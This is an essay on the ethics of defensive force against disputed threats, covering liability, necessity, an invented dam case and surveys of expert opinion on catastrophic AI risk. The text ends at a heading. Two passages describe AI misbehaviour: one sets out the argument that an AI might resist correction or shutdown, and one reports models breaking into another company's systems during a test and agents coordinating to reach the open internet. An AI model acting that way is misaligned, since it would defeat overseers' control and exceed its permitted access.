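# Defensive action when experts disagree about whether a threat exists

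## What must be true before harming someone in defence is justified?

Injuring or killing another person is ordinarily a grave wrong, but almost everyone makes an exception for defensive force, which means harming a person or destroying property to stop a harm that the defender thinks that person is causing. Philosophers and lawyers usually discuss this exception with plain dangers in mind, such as a man with a knife. The limits of the exception are much less clear for a contested threat, meaning a claimed danger whose existence qualified experts dispute after studying much the same evidence. Someone who uses force against such a threat may later learn that the person she injured was endangering nobody.

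The rules for justified defence come from plain cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) begins with one in which Attacker is trying to kill Victim out of jealousy at Victim's success. Victim can save his own life only by throwing a grenade at Attacker. Nearly everyone except strict pacifists agrees that Victim may throw it.

### The four conditions

Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, lists four conditions that philosophers generally agree defensive harm must meet to be justified. The defender must face an unjustified threat. There must be some ground for putting the defender's interests ahead of the target's, usually that the target is liable to defensive harm. The force must be necessary to avert the threat, and it must be proportionate to it.

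The threat must be one of unjust harm, meaning harm that the person facing it has done nothing to bring on himself. If Attacker sees the grenade coming and draws a pistol, he is in mortal danger, but he cannot claim self-defence, because he created that danger by trying to commit murder. The harm also lies in the future, if only by a second or two, so any claim that a threat exists is a forecast, though an easy one in the grenade case.

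A person is liable to defensive harm when he has lost his right against it through his own conduct. According to Jeff McMahan's *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), killing someone who is liable to be killed neither wrongs him nor violates his rights. Attacker has no ground for complaint if the grenade hits him, and nobody owes him compensation. By contrast, suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an engineer diverts it down a side-track, where it will kill one workman. Many people think the engineer may divert it. If they are right, the reason is that five lives greatly outweigh one. The workman keeps his right against being killed, so it seems that someone owes his family compensation.

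Liability also differs from desert. McMahan points out that if a man deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody needs to die. Liability implies no such reason. It determines who should bear a harm when someone must, and it does not justify punishment.

Philosophers disagree about which conduct makes a person liable, and much of the disagreement concerns the case of a careful driver. She maintains her car well and drives attentively, but a freak failure sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can save himself only by blowing it up with her inside. On one view she is not liable, because she is not to blame for anything. Judith Jarvis Thomson held that blame is irrelevant. In her view, a person who will otherwise violate your right not to be killed has no right that you not kill her, even if the wind has blown her down a well on top of you. McMahan's position lies between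 these two. He argues that the driver knew that driving carries a tiny risk to others and chose to drive anyway, so if one of the two must be harmed, it is fairer that it be her. He does not extend this to a man whose phone a villain has secretly wired to a bomb, since that man had no reason to think that making a call was dangerous. Critics discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that the pedestrian also chose to walk beside a road, and that it might be fairer to toss a coin. The disagreement matters for contested threats because the people who create them tend to resemble the careful driver far more than they resemble Attacker. They mean no harm, and they have respectable authority for believing that there is no danger.

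If killing an attacker and breaking her leg are equally likely to stop the attack, necessity requires the defender to break her leg. Lazar shows that the less harmful option is not always required when the options differ in their chance of success. Suppose that disarming the attacker would crack one of her ribs and has a 50% chance of working, while shooting her dead has a 90% chance. It would be strange to tell the defender that he must accept the worse odds because a cracked rib is the smaller harm. But if disarming her had an 85% chance, killing her for the extra five points would look wrong. Lazar concludes that the defender has to compare his options in pairs, asking whether the extra risk of harm he would impose reduces the risk to the victims by enough to justify it. The comparison uses the evidence that a reasonable person in his place would have, so a hidden button that would have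 raised a barrier does not count against him if he could not have known about it.

Even necessary force must be proportionate. In one of the encyclopedia's cases, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can defend herself only with a flamethrower. Using it would be necessary to stop the slap, but obviously wrong. How much harm is proportionate depends on who suffers it. A defender may do more harm to a culpable attacker than the attacker threatens to do to him. If defensive force would also harm a bystander, the good it achieves must far outweigh that harm.

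### The dam case

In practice, defenders often cannot tell whether these conditions hold. Lazar (2018) argues in *In Dubious Battle* that this is the central difficulty for any ethics of killing, since the uncertainty is greatest where the stakes are highest. We can examine this difficulty with an invented example.

A company is raising a dam above a town. Of the hundred engineers who have studied the same data, ten put the chance that the dam will burst at 50% and ninety put it at 0.5%. A woman who lives in the town believes the ten. She can stop the work only by using force that would gravely injure the foreman. May she use that force?

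Suppose a burst would drown a thousand people. The expected number of deaths is 500 on the estimate of the ten and five on the estimate of the ninety. (A plain average of all hundred estimates is 5.45%, or about 55 deaths, though whether averaging is the right way to treat such a disagreement is disputed.) Even five expected deaths are worse than one injured man. If proportionality were only a matter of multiplying probability by lives, the resident could pass the test while conceding that the ninety were right, and so could anyone else with a frightening enough forecast. That is a reason to distrust the multiplication, at least as a complete test, and to look harder at the other conditions.

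The resident cannot know whether the foreman is liable to defensive harm without first settling the question that divides the engineers, which is whether the dam will burst. If it will, the foreman resembles the careful driver. He is blameless, but on McMahan's account he may be liable because raising a dam is a risky activity and he chose to take part in it. If the dam is sound, he has done nothing to lose any right, and the resident would be injuring a man with the same claim to be left alone as any passer-by.

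Philosophers who write about mistaken defence usually have a different sort of case in mind. In McMahan's version a villain points a gun at someone, fully intending to kill him. Both of them reasonably believe that the gun is loaded, and it is not. The intended victim can kill the villain just before he pulls the trigger. Most people think that he may, and McMahan doubts that the villain would be wronged, since he is culpably attempting murder and has forced his victim to act on a belief that was reasonable. Some theorists say something similar about a prankster who points a realistic fake gun at a stranger and shouts that it is time to die. She is an apparent threat, someone who seems about to do harm but in fact is not, and she is at fault for seeming so. (McMahan still inclines to the view that killing the man with the empty gun is excusable rather than justified. That is part of a wider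 dispute over whether to judge a defender by how things really are or by what the evidence supports.)

None of this carries over easily to the dam. In the gun case, one hidden fact, the empty chamber, misleads everyone present, and anyone who saw it would change their mind at once. No such fact is hidden from the engineers, who have the same measurements but disagree about what they mean, such as whether the behaviour of the rock under the old wall is a good guide to its behaviour under a higher one. Another set of measurements might leave them just as divided.

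The foreman is also neither trying to hurt anyone nor pretending to, so the explanations of why the villain and the prankster are liable do not apply to him. He is more like the innocent man in another of McMahan's cases, whose car breaks down one night. The man knocks at a house to ask to use the telephone, unaware that his identical twin, a notorious murderer, has escaped from a nearby prison. The frightened resident mistakes him for the twin and lunges at him with a knife.

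Time also matters. The man facing the gun has a second or so. Philosophers who design harder cases often stipulate that the defender cannot inquire further, as van der Vossen (2016) does in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense* with a defender called Annie. She believes that a man is about to detonate a bomb that will kill at least a hundred people. One method would certainly stop him but would kill five innocent people. Of two other methods, one would kill only the bomber and the other would kill him and ninety-five innocent people, and she does not know which is which. Van der Vossen argues that she should use the method that kills five rather than gamble on one of the others. The case works only because he adds that she has no time to collect more evidence.

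The resident has time, unlike someone who must choose now between using a grenade and dying. She can ask some of the ninety why they are so confident, press the company to pay for an outside review, or go to court. What she learns may change her estimate, and some of these steps might also stop the work without injuring anybody. Lazar's test of necessity requires her to weigh those less harmful alternatives, each with its own chance of success, though they may all fail.

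### What a defender can be wrong about

A resident who injures the foreman could be mistaken in several distinct ways. She could be wrong that the harm will come, if the dam would have stood for a century.

A defender could be right that a threat exists and wrong about who is responsible for it. The householder in the storm is right that a murderer is at large, but he attacks his brother. At the dam, the flaw might lie in a design that the foreman never drew, or in the owner's decision to ignore a warning that never reached the foreman. Who is liable to defensive harm is also partly a moral question. If one person makes arrows, a second poisons them and a third shoots them, many people think that all three are liable, but some philosophers think that only the shooter is liable, or that only the shooter is liable to be killed. A foreman who carries out other people's plans might be like the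 shooter or like one of the other two.

She could also be right about the danger and the foreman's part in it but wrong that injuring him would help. The company could hire another foreman within the week, and it might use the attack to discredit the ten engineers' warnings.

Most of what follows is about whether the harm will come at all, since that is what experts dispute when a threat is contested. Whether the act would work also matters, partly because that is part of what defence means. The philosopher Helen Frowe argues that hurting someone counts as defence only if the injury itself serves to stop the danger. If the work would go on as before after the resident injured the foreman, then on Frowe's view the resident has not defended the town, even if the resident's reading of the geology is sound.

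A well-known objection to making success a requirement is the case of Wayne, who is surrounded by men coming to kill him and has enough bullets for one or two of them but no hope of surviving. Many people think he may shoot, and some philosophers explain this by saying that he defends his honour or moral standing even though he cannot defend his life. That explanation does not apply to the resident, because it depends on the attackers really trying to wrong Wayne, and the foreman is not trying to wrong anyone.

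The other, practical reason is that large dangers usually have many people behind them, so removing one person seldom removes the danger. Suppose there is one chance in twenty that injuring the foreman ends the project for good. The attack then lowers the chance of a flood by 2.5 percentage points on the estimate of the ten engineers, and by 0.025 of a point on the estimate of the other ninety. On either estimate, the foreman is almost certain to be injured. Becoming more alarmed about the dam would raise the value of stopping the project but not the chance that the attack stops it, and a badly frightened person can easily confuse the two.

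Artificial intelligence (AI) has made these questions practical. Some experts think that AI could kill everyone, while others think this is close to impossible, though both groups can read the same research and examine many of the same systems. As with the dam, nobody can settle the matter with a simple check, the way one can check whether a gun is loaded. The people building the systems generally aren't trying to hurt anybody, and they would die along with everyone else if the worst forecast came true. The dispute is harder than the engineers' in one respect, because engineers can count past dam failures and look for what those dams had in common, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to estimate a rate from.

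## How far do experts disagree about catastrophic risk from AI?

Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary about as widely as the engineers' estimates in the dam case, but they do not divide as neatly into two groups. The share of experts who seem alarmed also depends on what pollsters ask and whom they count as experts.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest-running measurement comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the October 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. They asked how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe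 disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16% because a minority gave very high figures.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news account of the survey, the researchers sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the same question rose to 10%, and the mean was 18%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

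The median doubled, but the underlying shift was small. In 2023 about 47% of respondents, averaged over the three versions, had already given at least 10%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a few more answers of 10% were enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The 2024 answers are also nearly two years old, and the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on.

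The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023, people whom AI Impacts asked about catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI gave a median probability of 10%, while those asked about catastrophe caused by AI advances in general gave 5%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more probable than AI catastrophe in general. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the most likely explanation is that the mention of losing control brought a frightening scenario to mind. Forecasts of timing are similarly inconsistent. In the 2024 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give the same chance that they could do every occupation until 2098.

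Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that questions framed this way inflate the danger. The most striking evidence is a study in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of other rare events, such as death by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies that someone who means 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. That seems right, though there could still be smaller distortions. She also concedes that nobody can tell how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and sees some evidence that the share is low. So anyone who cites the survey for a 10% chance that AI will kill everybody is claiming more than the respondents did.

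Nine out of ten people who received the 2024 invitation never answered it, and those who did might be unusually worried. Self-selection can have a large effect. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a median answer between 40% and 60% to a slightly altered version of the same question before the event began. AI Impacts has some good reasons to think that self-selection does not affect its own surveys much. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. The median was also still 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

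O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, formed a very different impression of the field by asking researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. They did not ask for probabilities, which they think conceal how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or some equally permanent ruin. Another 4% named the problem of keeping AI in line with human values or under human control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%.

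These results are compatible with those of AI Impacts, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of disaster in the long run and still worry more about the fraud she reads about every week. But the two teams disagree about method. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, while AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The higher figure matches the number of people who began the questionnaire, and the lower one matches the number whose answers O'Donovan's team analysed. Both are well below the 15% that AI Impacts achieved in 2023.

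### Forecasters and expert panels

People who know how AI systems work are not necessarily good at predicting events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included both experts and superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Grace and colleagues report that the 88 superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts gave 3%, and 15 specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. These groups were small, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from about 0.5% to 10%.

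The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 participants in the second wave of questions, including 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, held in May and June 2026, which defined catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, a much lower bar than extinction. If AI progresses slowly, the median expert puts the chance that it causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2%. If progress by 2030 is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work, the figure is 10%. For catastrophe by 2030, the figures are 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress.

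A median doesn't show how far apart the panelists are. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in forecasts on the panel's early questions, most of which were about AI progress, came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In the dam case, by contrast, each engineer settled on one number. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% of AI researchers thought that good outcomes from highly capable AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

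*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent study designed to bring experts to a consensus. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. The panel gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carry on as they are. It gave AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance.

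These numbers look far more alarming than LEAP's, mainly because "catastrophe" covers much more. The Delphi panel's definition included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy. A single hurricane can cost $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. The experts also disagreed about what to fear most. IDM's trade-press account, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, reports that weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, though only 26.8% of the experts put them among their top three concerns.

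The International AI Safety Report, which surveys the research on behalf of many governments, covers threats ranging from biased algorithms to catastrophic loss of control. It reviews evidence and does not poll experts, so it has no sample or median to compare with those of expert surveys.

No forecaster has a track record on human extinction. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be checked within a few years at most, and no one knows whether that skill carries over to an event without precedent. AI Impacts advises treating its own numbers as rough estimates, and thinks the best response to them is often urgent further study rather than action on the exact figures.

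### Why the disagreement persists

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics work together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was about 0.12%. Neither side moved far towards the other, and they expected even one of the best questions they found to close only about one percentage point of the gap. They were much closer about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

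The two sides disagree largely because they start from different priors, the probabilities they assign before looking at the particular evidence. Someone who thinks first of how rarely anything wipes out a species as widespread as ours will start very low, while someone who thinks first of what happened to other animals once humans became cleverer than them will start much higher. Suppose both then see evidence that is three times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as it is if it isn't. By the rules of probability, the sceptic should move from 0.12% to about 0.36%, and the worried person from 20% to about 43%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points.

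They also disagree about how AI will develop. In LEAP's forecasts, the median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid. Many researchers have doubted that progress will be rapid. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people.

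The other dispute is over whether a theoretical argument is evidence at all. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main argument for worrying. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do, so a powerful system may end up with a goal that differs from ours. Whatever its goal, the system will probably find it useful to stay in operation and acquire resources, which philosophers call the instrumental convergence thesis. It may therefore resist attempts to correct it or switch it off. If it has become much more intelligent than people, perhaps by improving itself, it will succeed.

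No one has observed the last step in the argument, and much of the rest is reasoning about systems that do not yet exist. Some experts therefore consider the argument speculation that should count for little compared with harms we can already measure. Others answer that reasoning is the only way to foresee a new kind of danger. AI Impacts adds that any policy decision relies on guesses about the future, so policymakers may as well hear the guesses of informed people.

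Critics also dispute particular steps in the argument. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values such as the wrongness of killing everyone. The usual reply is that a system can understand human values without caring about them, just as a con man understands honesty. Some LEAP forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The reply is that rules may come too late if AI advances quickly, and forecasters on both sides agreed that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt.

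The most popular objection in the press is that talk of extinction distracts attention from the harm AI does now. Critics say such talk also feeds hype and investment and lets technology executives dominate the discussion. Swoboda and colleagues reply that there is no evidence that fear of extinction caused the investment boom, which the success of ChatGPT explains more simply, and that more money could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Even if the objection is sound, the risk of extinction could still be real, because the objection concerns only what people should discuss.

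Both sides can also find support in the same new evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the researchers' knowledge. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, later reports described both gaps in OpenAI's testing procedures and hundreds of AI agents coordinating to reach the open internet. Worried experts can cite the coordination as an early case of losing control, while sceptics can cite the gaps as an ordinary engineering failure that people can fix. All the surveys and panels above predate the incident, so nobody yet knows how much it has changed opinion.

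### Who counts as an expert?

The resident in the dam case had a hundred qualified engineers to consult. With AI, somebody has to choose the hundred experts, and the choice affects the answer. About 26% of the 2024 AI Impacts sample put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 25% or more, while the median superforecaster in 2022 put the chance of extinction by 2100 at less than 0.5%. Some of that difference comes from differences in the questions asked. Optimism also varies between groups. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports a comparable survey in which only 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact.

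Machine-learning researchers have an obvious claim to expertise on this risk, since they build the systems and know how they fail. But whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on politics, competition between companies and how quickly institutions react, and training in computer science is little help in judging those. Most of these researchers have not studied the question closely. Only about 10% of respondents to the 2023 survey said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

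Some researchers who study AI safety give very high estimates of the risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". These researchers chose to speak publicly, and newspapers have more reason to print high estimates than low ones, so these views may not be representative.

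People who study the danger tend to fear it more. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern among ordinary AI researchers, with those who had thought more about the risks assigning higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The pattern is hard to interpret because the survey results fit two explanations. Perhaps thinking about the problem teaches people that it is serious. But people who already find it serious are also more likely to spend time on it, and they may then spend that time mostly with one another.

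AI company leaders can see systems that nobody outside their companies has tested. In 2023 several of them, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, signed a statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* recounts. They also have the most money at stake, though it is not obvious whether that leads them to overstate or understate the risk. A warning may invite regulation, but it also suggests to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards the warnings as a diversion by people heavily invested in the industry. Murphy and colleagues found that the great majority of forecasts by LEAP's experts predicted much slower progress than company leaders, who warn that superintelligence is imminent.

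## Is a defender judged by the facts or by the evidence?

A mistaken defender can seem blameless or terrible depending on whether we judge her by the facts, by the evidence she had, or by what she believed. The philosopher Derek Parfit defined a sense of "wrong" for each, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* quotes his definitions. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent believed what the available evidence supports, and those beliefs were true. An act can also be permissible in each of these senses.

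A villain points an empty gun at his victim, and everyone reasonably believes it is loaded. The victim may not kill him if she is judged by the facts, because he cannot hurt anybody. She may if she is judged by the evidence or by her own beliefs. Small changes to the case can make her beliefs differ from the evidence.

| Version of the gun case | Facts | Evidence | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gun is empty, everything suggests it is loaded, and the defender thinks it is loaded | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted |
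| The gun is empty and the defender watched someone unload it, but she panics and thinks it is loaded | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted |
| The gun is loaded, everything suggests it is a toy, and the defender thinks it is a toy but shoots anyway | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong |

All three descriptions can be true of a single act. Philosophers disagree about which of them determines whether the defender had a justification or only an excuse. Thomson (1991) explains the difference in *Self-Defense*. If Peter merely has an excuse for killing Paul, he ought not to have done it, but he is less at fault than he would otherwise have been, and perhaps not at fault at all. If morality permitted him to kill Paul, he did nothing he ought not to have done.

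### Only a real threat permits force

According to objectivism, a defender may use force only against a real threat, and someone who makes a blameless mistake has an excuse. Thomson reaches this view by taking a clear case and removing one feature at a time. A man who hates you drives a truck at you in a meadow, and you can stop him only by blowing up the truck with an anti-tank gun. You may do so. Now suppose the driver is innocent, because a villain has injected him with a drug that makes him temporarily insane. Thomson thinks you may still blow up the truck. Finally, suppose a villain pushes a fat man off a cliff towards the deck where you are sunbathing. He will crush you unless you shift your awning, which will send him to his death on the road below. Thomson thinks you may shift it, although the man is not doing anything.

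So neither malice nor action can explain the permission. In all these cases, the person will kill you unless you stop him. (Thomson goes on to argue that this is not quite enough, and that what matters is the violation of your right not to be killed.) That explanation does not cover someone who will not kill you, however dangerous he looks. But Thomson's cases are all certain ones, and she expressly leaves open what to say when the harm is only more or less probable, as it is in any contested threat.

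McMahan (2005), in *Self-Defense and Culpability*, takes up the problem of mistakes directly, using a case from the legal philosopher Kimberly Kessler Ferzan. A woman puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the chambers, points it at a man's head and begins to squeeze the trigger. He kills her. The bullet turns out to have been in another chamber. McMahan's argument that he was not justified has two premises:

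1. If the man had known that the chamber was empty, killing her would have been wrong.
2. Not knowing a morally crucial fact cannot make a wrong act right.
3. So killing her was wrong, although he acted reasonably and has a full excuse.

Ferzan accepts the first premise, and it is hard to reject, since the killing would have been pointless. The second premise is more doubtful, because McMahan lets ignorance matter elsewhere. Like Lazar, he thinks that a harmless way out does not make force unnecessary if the defender did not know about it. His example is the shoulder grip Mr Spock uses to disable attackers in *Star Trek*. His critics can ask why it should be any different when the defender does not know that a gun's chamber is empty.

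McMahan has a partial answer. Force against a real attack achieves something even if a better method exists, but the man facing the revolver had no reason to kill, because there was nothing to prevent. This difference is real, but it only helps McMahan if a reason must be a fact about the world. If good evidence can also supply a reason, the man had an excellent one. So the answer depends on the original disagreement over whether to judge a defender by the facts or by the evidence.

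McMahan also raises a difficulty for his own side. Suppose the man does nothing and the woman pulls the trigger, but there is no bullet in the gun. She has obviously done something seriously wrong, yet judged by the facts there was no risk. McMahan suggests that her wrongful intention is itself a fact that makes the act wrong. Many objectivists cannot accept this, because they think intentions have no bearing on what a person may do. Thomson holds that a man acts permissibly, though culpably, if he gives his wife what he believes is poison but is actually the medicine she needs. McMahan concedes that most people will find his verdict on the man with the revolver at his head absurd, but he thinks calling the killing justified is absurd too.

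### A permission that the defender can use

In 2010 Helen Frowe argued that an account of permissible defence should be practical, and that objectivism is not. Her argument can be set out like this:

1. An account of permissible defence must enable a defender to work out beforehand what she may do.
2. Defenders have only appearances to go on, and they cannot always distinguish a real threat from an apparent one.
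3. Objectivism gives them different permissions in cases that they cannot tell apart.
4. So objectivism cannot guide defenders, and we should reject it.

Frowe bases the permission to kill in self-defence on the defender's reasonable belief that she is innocent and that the other person will kill her unless she kills him. Frowe applies this to an actor rehearsing a gangster play who doesn't notice a passer-by, points a replica gun in her direction and announces that he is going to kill her. Frowe thinks the passer-by may kill him, although he has done nothing to make himself liable.

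Ferzan thinks the facts determine whether a right of self-defence arises, and that it arises only if the target is culpable. Once it has arisen, the defender's own beliefs determine what force is necessary and proportionate. In her view, then, the man may kill the woman with the revolver, but nobody is justified in killing an actor by mistake.

McMahan replies that Ferzan has not escaped the problem. Suppose a villain has persuaded the woman that she is taking part in a psychology experiment, that the gun holds a blank and that the terrified man is pretending. The man's situation looks the same to him as before, but on Ferzan's view he has lost his justification. McMahan also objects to letting the defender's beliefs settle everything besides the attacker's culpability. Suppose a different woman is about to pinch a man out of spite. He mistakes this for a lethal attack, overlooks an easy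 retreat, and hits her on the head harder than he meant to, killing her. On Ferzan's account, the killing is justified because she was culpable, even if all his beliefs were unreasonable. That seems a good reason for anyone who rejects objectivism to rely on the evidence instead of belief alone, as Frowe does by requiring the belief to be reasonable.

Steinhoff (2013), in *Helen Frowe's "Practical Account of Self-Defence"*, argues that a rule based on facts can guide a defender even if it permits different acts from a rule based on evidence. A recipe that calls for three cups of flour guides a cook, even though the jar might contain something that only looks like flour. If appearances are all anyone can go on, a person who may shoot attackers will behave the same way as a person who may shoot apparent attackers. Steinhoff adds that wording the rule in terms of facts reminds people of what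 matters. It would be strange, for instance, to tell medical students that they may inject what appears to be the right dose.

The comparison with recipes works because the cook is already sure that the jar contains flour. If she thought it equally likely to contain plaster, an instruction to use flour would not help, because it would not tell her how sure she needs to be before she bakes. A defender who is convinced that she is under attack is like the cook who is sure, so the wording of the rule makes little difference to her. The resident in the dam case is like the cook who is unsure, because she knows that the experts disagree. She needs a rule that mentions evidence or risk somewhere, even if objectivists are right that such a rule only tells her what is reasonable.

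Steinhoff's other criticism is that Frowe has only moved the problem. A defender can be wrong about whether her belief is reasonable, just as she can be wrong about the gun, and someone who is drugged or hypnotised may not realise that his thinking is impaired. Frowe's account therefore also gives different permissions to people who cannot tell their situations apart. She might reply that assessing one's own evidence is usually easier than seeing inside a gun. That is true, but less obviously so when a hundred engineers interpret the same measurements differently.

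Frowe treats defence as a special case, to be judged by appearances, because it is urgent and leaves no time for the investigation we would normally demand. Steinhoff points out that a hasty mistake may kill an innocent person, so urgency also gives us a reason to demand more care. In any case, Frowe's reason for leniency does not apply to the resident, who has time to investigate.

### Fighting back, stepping in and paying

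The choice between facts and evidence also affects what other people may do, as in McMahan's case of a householder who lunges with a knife at a murderer's harmless twin. In a fuller version, the authorities have warned the householder that the escaped killer will attack anyone on sight.

On the objectivist view, the householder acts wrongly but has an excuse. This easily explains why the twin may defend himself and why a neighbour may help him. Steinhoff regards this as an advantage of objectivism, since its rules guide third parties as well as defenders. Frowe holds that it can be permissible to harm people who are not liable to be harmed, so on her account a police officer who knew the twin was innocent would still not know whether to stop the householder.

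However, a defender's lack of justification does not automatically permit a bystander to stop him. In the revolver case, McMahan thinks the man acts without justification, but that a bystander who knows the gun holds only a blank still may not kill him to save the woman. She culpably created the crisis, so if one of the two must die, it should be her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proposal by David Clark, who argues that people who culpably appear dangerous keep their right not to be harmed but lose what normally goes with it, including the right to complain, to fight back, to receive help and to claim compensation. On this view, the twin keeps all of these because he did nothing culpable.

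Jonathan Quong combines elements of both views. According to Christie (2022), in *Mortal Mistakes*, Quong accepts that the householder acts permissibly relative to his evidence but holds that he is still liable. The permission depends on the false assumption that the man at the door has lost his right not to be attacked. Quong thinks that when we treat someone as lacking a right, we take a risk with his moral status, and it is reasonable for us to bear the consequences if we are wrong. The man at the door may therefore injure the householder without wronging him, and a third party may help the man do so. The householder may not fight back, and nobody owes him compensation for his injuries.

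Christie defends the rival view that only culpable people are liable, and doubts that the case proves Quong's point. The householder is meant to be blameless, but he sounds rash. Most people who heard such a warning would lock the door, and a visitor who merely looks like a wanted man has not shown a weapon. So if we feel that the twin is allowed to fight back, that may be only because we blame the householder. Christie adds that the twin might be allowed to defend himself even if the householder is not liable, because people may give their own lives extra weight. That would not show that a stranger ought to take the twin's side.

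Christie also rejects Quong's comparison with gambling. It can be fair to make gamblers bear their losses because they choose to gamble, but a person who believes that a killer is at his door has little choice. He could avoid every such gamble only by never defending himself. This objection is persuasive in an emergency but much weaker in the dam case, where the resident can decline to injure the foreman and still do a great deal to protect the town.

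There are also intermediate positions. *Defensive Liability Without Culpability* (Bazargan 2016) uses the term "minimally responsible threatener" for people who bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat without being culpable, including some whose evidence justified their mistake. Several philosophers think such people are liable to less harm than a culpable attacker would be. *Enforcement Rights against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion* (Vallentyne 2022) defends using force against an attacker who justifiably but falsely believes he is acting permissibly, provided the force reduces the harm from the attack. Even if the householder is liable, the twin could have stepped aside, and so seems to wrong him by killing him.

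Compensation for the twin is less controversial. Like the workman on the trolley's side-track, he has done nothing to lose his right not to be harmed, so if the householder wounds him he has a strong claim to compensation, whether the householder was justified or merely excused. But a person who is owed compensation does not always have a right to resist. If the state demolishes a house to build a road, it owes the owner compensation, but the owner may not use force against the builders.

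### What ordinary people think

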